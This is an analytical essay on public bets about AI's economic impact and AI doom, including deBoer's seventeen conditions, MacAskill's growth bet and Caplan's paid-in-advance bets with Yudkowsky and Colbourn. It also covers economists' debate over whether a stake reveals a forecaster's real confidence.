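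The lower threshold has a different weakness because the bet's conditions don't mention AI. Karnofsky wanted to express the idea that AI would make things "extremely crazy", but a nuclear war or natural pandemic that halved world output would also win him the bet. He might have trouble collecting after such a disaster, as he would with a bet on human survival.

If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, the monetary stake is cancelled, but the bet still gets an official winner. Caplan named three backup adjudicators for that case, starting with Tabarrok. MacAskill and Moll's terms don't mention death.

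### deBoer's seventeen conditions

deBoer offered his own bet to Scott Alexander in February 2026. He would stake $5,000 that the US economy would remain basically normal for three years, and he defined "normal" with 17 conditions. All of them had to hold on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* lets traders bet on each condition separately.

| Condition | Chance, according to traders |
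|---|---|
| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | 78% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers have together lost no more than 45% of their jobs | 85% |
| Real GDP is no more than 30% below or 35% above its 2026 level | 86% |
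| People with a bachelor's degree earn at least 30% more than those with only high school | 87% |
| The richest 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Professional and business services have lost no more than 35% of their jobs | 87% |
| The S&P 500 is no more than 60% below or 225% above its 2026 level | 87% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are working or looking for work | 87% |
| The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
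| Median household income hasn't fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| Inflation averages between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500 | 91% |
| The median real wage in computing and mathematics has fallen by no more than 60% | 92% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is below 0.60 | 92% |

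Most of the limits are very generous, and several readers thought them absurd. DeBoer would still win if unemployment reached 17%. He replied to Kling that unemployment had hit 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had struggled to find limits that other kinds of catastrophe wouldn't break.

But deBoer wins only if all 17 conditions hold. If each had an independent 97% chance of holding, deBoer's chance of winning would be 0.97¹⁷, or about 60%. At 95% each, it would be about 42%.

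The conditions aren't independent, because a boom or collapse big enough to break one would probably break several. If they were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 8%, the product of the 17 prices in the table. The chance can't exceed 71%, the price of the least likely condition. In February 2026, the Manifold market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put deBoer's chance at 60%, near the top of that range. Kling also put it at 60%, although he expected many or all of the limits to fail within six or eight years.

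Some conditions matter much more than others. GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years without exceeding the limit on GDP growth. But unless people also worked far more hours, productivity growth would exceed its limit of 20%, or about 6.3% a year, and deBoer would lose.

The condition about occupations was probably a mistake, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics groups jobs at several levels and deBoer didn't say which one he meant. At the broadest level there are 22 civilian groups. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs in three years, deBoer would face about a 2% risk. The same chance for each of roughly 800 detailed occupations would raise the risk to 55%. One Manifold trader pointed to interpreters and translators, whom AI could displace without much effect on the wider economy. A reader of deBoer's newsletter suggested counting only categories with at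 least a million jobs.

Alexander declined the three-year version. In his reply, quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he put his median date for AGI in the early 2030s and said effects this large might take a few more years. He offered to make the same bet for 2036. deBoer called this a retreat from an extravagant claim, according to TBPN's interview summary, *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). The two don't appear to have agreed on any version since.

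The charge of retreating seems unfair. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) later gave a 25% chance of AGI (AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs) by 2027. He also gave a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs less than three years after becoming able to do them. A reader of Astral Codex Ten multiplied the two and got about a 6% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge work by 2030. Someone with those beliefs has little reason to bet $5,000 at even money on an upheaval by February 2029, unless he is counting on the condition about translators.

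deBoer had good reason to refuse the counter-offer as well. Over ten years, GDP growth of just 3.1% a year would break the 35% limit, and productivity growth of 1.9% a year would break the 20% one. Alexander presumably didn't mean to keep the three-year numbers, but if they had shaken hands on "the same bet for 2036", he could have won in a fairly ordinary decade.

### AI without growth, and growth without AI

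A bettor who expects human-level AI can be right about the technology and still lose all of these bets. Alexander gave a 50% chance that at least ten years would pass between AI being able to do most knowledge work and AI actually doing half of it. In what appears to be his own reply under his June post, he doubted that employment would collapse even then, because AI already wrote over 90% of code and the market for programmers had barely changed. If AGI arrived in 2030 and companies took ten years to adopt it, Moll would probably win.

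GDP can also miss what AI produces. It values most output at what buyers pay, so if AI does 100 times as much work at a hundredth of the price, spending stays the same. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but it is hard to measure how much more a better chatbot answer is worth. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate spending on AI computing power at about $250 billion a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026). The newsletter Import AI quotes an estimate that the US AI economy was about that size in 2025 and growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality.

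A different way of counting this output could therefore affect the bet. In the kind of index the BEA uses for real GDP, a sector adds about its share of spending times the natural logarithm of its growth factor. AI's share would be about 0.8%, and growth of 2,600% is a factor of 27, so the sector would add 0.8% × 3.3, or nearly three percentage points a year. If its share reached 5% and it kept improving at that rate, it would add about 16 points, enough for MacAskill to win without any change in what AI could do. The bet's terms cover the BEA dropping the series but not changing its methods.

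Investment in AI can raise GDP before the technology proves useful. EconoTimes cites a report that AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026. Data centres count as output when companies build them, even if they later stand idle. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that the figures can overstate AI's immediate contribution for this reason while understating its wider effect on productivity.

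Output can also jump for reasons unrelated to AI. One of deBoer's readers, who made his own growth bet with the AI Futures team, based his limits on the historical record and gave US growth in 1942 as 18.9%, which is more than 17% per head after allowing for population growth of about 1%. Factories were producing for the Second World War, and a mobilisation on that scale before 2034 would win MacAskill's bet.

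## What a stake shows about a forecaster's confidence

MacAskill can think he will probably lose his growth bet and still have good reason to make it, because he breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 20%. Economists disagree about how much a stake reveals. Three of the main participants, Caplan, Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen, teach at George Mason University.

### The case for betting

During the 2012 US presidential election, Nate Silver, who blogged about his election model at the New York Times, gave Barack Obama a high chance of winning and offered to bet one of his critics. The newspaper's public editor called the offer inappropriate. Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that betting costs a bullshitter more than someone who means what they say, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

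He also answered the worry that the bet gave Silver a reason to want Obama to win. Silver's model gave Obama a 75–80% chance, or odds between 3:1 and 4:1. At those odds, Silver should have been happy to take either side, so a coin toss could decide which one he took.

Being willing to take either side of a bet reveals much more about a forecaster's belief than taking one side. A person who bets on Obama at 3:1 thinks his chance of winning is above 75%, but a person who would also take the other side of that bet must think it is very close to 75%.

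The coin toss, though, removes the penalty for exaggerating. Suppose Silver believed Obama had a 75% chance of winning but published 90%, and the winner collects $100. Backing Obama would cost him $90 for a bet he thinks is worth $75, and backing Mitt Romney would cost him $10 for a bet he thinks is worth $25. He would expect to lose $15 on the first bet and gain $15 on the second, so if a coin toss chose his side, he would expect to break even. He would expect to lose money by exaggerating only if his critic chose the side.

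Caplan goes further than Tabarrok, writing on Econlib in 2016, "Now I think people who don't bet are knaves." Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". Caplan answered in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that such a duty taxes thinking out loud only when the thinker refuses to back down after hearing good criticism.

### Cowen's ten dollars

In 2013 Cowen bet Caplan that US unemployment would not fall below 5% in the next 20 years. Cowen risked $10 to win $1, so he needed a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. The rate reached 4.9% in January 2016. In *I Win My Long-Term Unemployment Bet with Tyler*, Caplan (2016) described Cowen's "extreme confidence" as badly misplaced.

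Cowen paid, but wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The employment to population ratio, revisited* (2016) that the episode showed what was wrong with betting on ideas. He thought bets lock people into positions, make them root for an outcome and end in a contest for status. He admitted that he had relied too much on the unemployment rate, and felt that he had won because he was the only one admitting what he had got wrong. He still suspected that something in the labor market had changed permanently, because other figures, such as the share of people with jobs, had recovered only partly.

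In a point-by-point reply on Econlib, Caplan argued that rooting for an outcome is harmless unless the bettor can influence it. He added that losing a bet doesn't prove a theory wrong, but is a reason to trust the theory and the person who holds it less. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson mocked the complaint by applying it to buying shoes.

The AI wagers offer little support for the idea that betting makes people stick to their views. Barnett, Besiroglu and Litt all conceded years before their deadlines, and Caplan changed his mind about AI within months of betting against it. But people who choose to bet in public may be unusually willing to admit mistakes. Cowen's point about status fits the wagers better, since much of the quarrel between Alexander and Vitor was about who had announced a victory to whom.

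Cowen also objects, more basically, that the sums are too small to matter. In posts collected on Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* page, he argues that a few dollars make little difference to a person's overall finances, so people make small bets for fun or pride, much as they support a sports team. To learn what someone really thinks, he would look at whom they married and how they spend their money and time. Elsewhere he has asked why anyone with Caplan's foresight doesn't own a successful hedge fund.

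Tabarrok answers that investments reveal only coarse beliefs, because there are far more possible futures than assets to buy. For example, nobody sells a share that pays out if an AI writes a Pulitzer-calibre book. Caplan added on Econlib (2021) that the stock market may already agree with him about unemployment, in which case he could be right and still make nothing from shares. But he could make money by betting directly on unemployment with someone who disagreed with him.

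Tabarrok concedes that bets can mislead too. The economics writer Noah Smith once made bets with two people who each thought he was an idiot. He had arranged the bets so that he couldn't lose, and neither opponent learned what he believed.

Some philosophers have tried to define a degree of belief as the odds at which a person would bet. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek criticised this definition in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). One of their examples is a monk who finds some things likelier than others but doesn't care what happens, so he has beliefs but no reason to bet on them. In the later *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson raise a problem that also affects people with ordinary desires, which is that being offered a bet can change the belief it was supposed to measure. A mathematician might give AI a 30% chance of proving some theorem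 by next year, until an employee of an AI company offers her a large bet that it will. The offer suggests that the employee knows something, so the odds she accepts will reflect what she thinks after hearing the offer.

### Forecasters who stated a probability and then traded

Tabarrok considers the dispute empirical, and there is a good experiment on a closely related question. Researchers on the Good Judgment Project, which ran large forecasting tournaments on world events, randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a prediction market with 113 yes-or-no questions. Traders had to state how likely they thought an event was before placing an order, so the researchers could compare each trader's stated belief with the order they placed at the same moment.

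Traders' stated probabilities and order prices had a correlation of 0.66. Even an honest trader's price needn't match their stated probability exactly, because they will want to buy below the price they think is fair. More tellingly, 16% of the orders would have lost money on average if the trader's own stated probability was right. The share was higher for orders that reversed an old position (28%) than for those that opened a new one (13%), probably because some traders accepted a poor price to lock in a gain.

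The researchers also measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Stated probabilities, weighted and adjusted | 0.210 |

The adjusted version used only recent statements, gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. It was slightly more accurate than the market, but the difference could have been due to chance. Averaging it with the market price, however, gave a significantly better forecast than the price alone, so people's statements contained information that their trades had not added to the price. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* describes related work in which teams of up to 15 people stated probabilities instead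 of trading. The teams' forecasts were the most accurate of all once an algorithm had combined them.

This is evidence against assuming that a stake shows what a forecaster really believes and a statement is just talk. But the volunteers weren't risking their own money. They received a $250 gift card for taking part and competed for a place on a leaderboard. Unlike pundits, they also had no audience to impress with a bold statement.

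### What else goes into the odds

A public wager differs from a trade in several ways that affect which odds a person will accept.

A reader of Caplan's remark about knaves replied that people can be confident in a belief and still dislike risk. That dislike matters more when the bet is a larger share of the bettor's wealth. If doubling their wealth would be exactly as good for someone as halving it would be bad, they need only a 50.3% chance of winning to stake 1% of it at even money, but a 63% chance to stake half. Small bets therefore indicate belief more accurately if the bettor takes them seriously, but they are also cheap enough to make for show.

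When a bettor's reputation would gain as much from winning as it would suffer from losing, the break-even probability moves towards 50%. Brundage, for example, risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on money alone. Suppose he also values the credit for winning at $20,000 and would pay the same amount to avoid the embarrassment of losing. He is then in effect risking $40,000 to win $22,000, and needs only a 65% chance. People who mind losing in public more than they enjoy winning will turn down bets that look profitable.

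Bettors have no reason to offer the worst odds they would accept. In April 2025, a LessWrong user called Remmelt looked for someone to take the other side of a bet on a crash in the AI market. He had guessed a 40% chance of a crash that year, though he would have gone lower for a strict definition. He explained that he wanted to make a profit, so he offered terms on which he would break even at about 11%. According to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he ended up risking $5,000 to win $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which breaks even at 17%. Those odds were closer to what his opponent would accept than to what he believed.

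His opponent has since written that he thinks he won the bet, and has asked for the money. A bettor who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of not being paid should reduce the expected winnings by a fifth.

A stake can understate a forecaster's confidence in a milestone if they doubt the judge. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a milestone will happen, but thinks there is a 15% chance that the judge will wrongly deny it if it does. Their chance of winning is 0.80 × 0.85, so they should bet as if they were 68% sure. If the judge is just as likely to award a milestone that didn't happen, their chance of winning rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points, to 71%.

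By the same arithmetic, two people who agree about AI can bet against each other, though an onlooker would probably take them for an optimist and a sceptic. Suppose both give the milestone an 80% chance, but only one worries that the judge will wrongly deny it was reached. The one who trusts the judge can risk $300 on the milestone, expecting to win 80% of the time and needing 75% to break even. The other can risk $100 against it, expecting to win 32% of the time and needing 25% to break even.

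### Lending money until the end of the world

In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan published the terms, which Yudkowsky had drafted. Yudkowsky loses if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan would also win, in theory, if someone in control of an AI used it to destroy the world on purpose.

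Paying the pessimist first solves the problem of collecting after an apocalypse. At first glance it also gives a probability, since someone who receives $100 and owes $200 only if the world survives should want at least a 50% chance that it won't. But this ignores 13 years of interest. Doubling money over 13 years takes a yearly return of

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5%

after inflation. Caplan wrote that he saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage after the end of the world either.

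To express Sumner's question as a calculation, let *d* be Yudkowsky's probability of doom and *r* the real interest rate at which he could borrow elsewhere. Whether he takes the bet or borrows elsewhere, he gets $100 now and repays only if the world survives.

| Source of the $100 | Expected repayment |
|---|---|
| Bank | (1 − *d*) × $100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ |
| Caplan | (1 − *d*) × $200 |

The factor (1 − *d*) appears in both rows, so it cancels when we compare them. Whether Yudkowsky puts the probability of doom at 1% or 99%, the bet is cheaper than the other loan if *r* is above 5.5% and more expensive if it is below. The same is true for Caplan's side, because a savings account would also be worthless to him if the world ended.

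The bet could reveal something about the confidence of a person who had no savings and couldn't borrow, but even then it would depend on how impatient they were. Someone who wants a 2% real return for waiting breaks even at a 35% chance of doom, while someone who wants 4% breaks even at 17%.

Yudkowsky said that his bet with Caplan didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, including one that AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky thought it would be funny to use Caplan's record to save the world, and insisted that the announcement mention how strongly he hoped to lose.

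One of the commenters described a more revealing bet. He had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survived. A loan that required repaying 100 times the original sum would be terrible on almost any schedule, so Yudkowsky must have thought that outcome very unlikely, although $10 gave him little reason to think hard about it.

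Caplan made a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Caplan announced on Bet On It in April 2026 that he had paid $250 and would receive $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. The real return of about 21% a year makes this a much worse loan for Colbourn than the earlier bet was for Yudkowsky. Caplan added that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, as he thought they should if they took their own view seriously.

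Colbourn had already explained why he accepts such terms when he made a bigger bet with a donor named Vasco Grilo. Grilo (2024) recorded in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he had given €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation. Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 60%, and roughly 50% by the time the money was due. His stated belief matches the simple reading of the odds, but he bet mainly to show how seriously he took the risk, and because he thought money for PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as the same amount in 2028.

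A reader told Colbourn that he could have taken out a loan. He replied that no bank would lend to him without a stable income, but that he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%. At that rate, €10,000 would have grown to about €14,200 by the time he had to repay it. He agreed to pay nearly €6,000 more than that, plus inflation, largely for publicity. Another reader thought this slightly harmful, because people learn less about a bettor's beliefs from a bet made to attract attention.

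Grilo's stake shows even less about AI. He put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, so he could treat it as zero and only had to estimate whether Colbourn would pay. Allowing for the 5% a year he could have earned on shares, he needed a 60% chance of getting the money.

Colbourn has offered to bet up to $250,000, but has had trouble guaranteeing payment. He was told that a contract using his house as collateral probably wouldn't be enforceable, and holding the money in escrow would defeat the purpose of getting it early. A pessimist can only really benefit from the money by spending it, which also makes them a risky borrower. As of December 2026, none of these three bets has come due.

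### Words and stakes compared

| Forecaster | What he said | What he staked | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria | $500 against $500 on his exams, with Barnett's share paid in advance | 37% |
| Brundage | Strongly confident of eight tasks out of ten by the end of 2027 | $20,000 against $2,000 | 91% |
| Marcus | Doubts that AI will get there, and says the odds don't measure how much | $2,000 against $20,000 | 9% |
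| Litt | AI "quite unlikely" to write a top paper on its own by 2030 | $750 against $250 | 75% |
| Yudkowsky | Fears that AI will end the world, but called the bet no strong stance | $200 in 2030 for $100 in 2017 | Depends on interest rates |
| MacAskill | Apparently gave no probability with the bet | $10,000 against $40,000 | 20% |
| Musk | AGI by 2029, then AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | Nothing | – |

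Caplan expressed much more confidence in his writing than his bet required. On the terms he accepted, someone who thought an AI had a 60% chance of getting the A's could have taken his side and expected to profit. Marcus's terms were even more favourable. A person who was 90% sure that AI would manage eight of the ten tasks could still have bet against Brundage. Caplan and Marcus were clearly sceptics, but the evidence for this is in what they wrote rather than in their stakes.

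Litt's stated confidence is more consistent with the odds he accepted. "Quite unlikely" might mean 5% or 20%, and he could have accepted 3:1 odds at either probability. His later concession doesn't show that he was bluffing, since a forecaster who is 80% sure should expect to lose one bet in five.

Taken at face value, Brundage's stake is the only one in the table that requires near-certainty, and it is consistent with what he and Marcus wrote about his confidence. But he is also the bettor who pledged to give the money away whatever happens, so his 91% is the least reliable number in the column, which has no number for Yudkowsky.

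None of the seven people published odds at which he would take either side of a bet. If MacAskill had offered to bet on fast growth at 20% and against it at 25%, readers would have known his probability to within five points.

### Silence and refusal

Caplan thinks that people who refuse all bets know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about. In Econlib (2017) he advised readers to stop following pundits who won't bet, and compared them to tennis "champions" who have never played a match in public.

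Following this advice usually reveals little about a pundit's sincerity, because almost everyone refuses to bet. Suppose 10% of the pundits who believe their own forecasts would accept a stranger's bet, compared with 2% of those who are bluffing. An observer who starts out thinking a pundit is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing should raise the probability of sincerity to 83% after an acceptance, but lower it only to 48% after a refusal, since most pundits of both kinds refuse.

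People can also have good reasons to refuse a bet without doubting their forecast. Some can't bet because of their job, which the New York Times's editors thought was the case for Silver. A commenter on *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* declined to bet large sums on short AI timelines because financial markets would probably give better odds, through options that pay out if real interest rates become very high. He thought a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion. Alexander turned down deBoer's bet because its deadline was earlier than his forecast.

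Refusing a bet says more about a forecaster's confidence when the terms are generous by the forecaster's own estimate. If someone gives AGI a 95% chance by 2029 but turns down an even-money bet on it, with a trusted judge and guaranteed payment, the usual excuses explain little of the refusal. In 2022, Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, which could mean a 70% chance or a 95% one. At 70%, he would have expected to gain about $200,000 from the $500,000 bet that Wadhwa and Marcus offered him, though he would have had to settle the terms first.

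Musk never answered, so he never refused either. In *Some points on betting*, Dourado writes that he was already getting a steady stream of hostile or eccentric challenges, and he assumed that Cowen, with more than 20 times as many Twitter followers, would find them exhausting. Musk is far more famous than Cowen, and replying to one critic would encourage others.

Even if Musk had accepted, the bet would have revealed little about his confidence. His fortune is hundreds of billions of dollars, so even the $10 million stake Marcus proposed in 2024 is a smaller share of his wealth than $5 is for someone with $100,000. By Cowen's standard, Musk's real stake is the money and time he has put into xAI. That suggests he expects AI to become very capable, but an AI company can make its owner rich without producing AGI by any particular date. It can also raise money more easily if investors believe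 AGI is close. Tabarrok's argument for a tax applies most clearly to someone in that position, who may profit from a bold forecast for years before anyone can check it.
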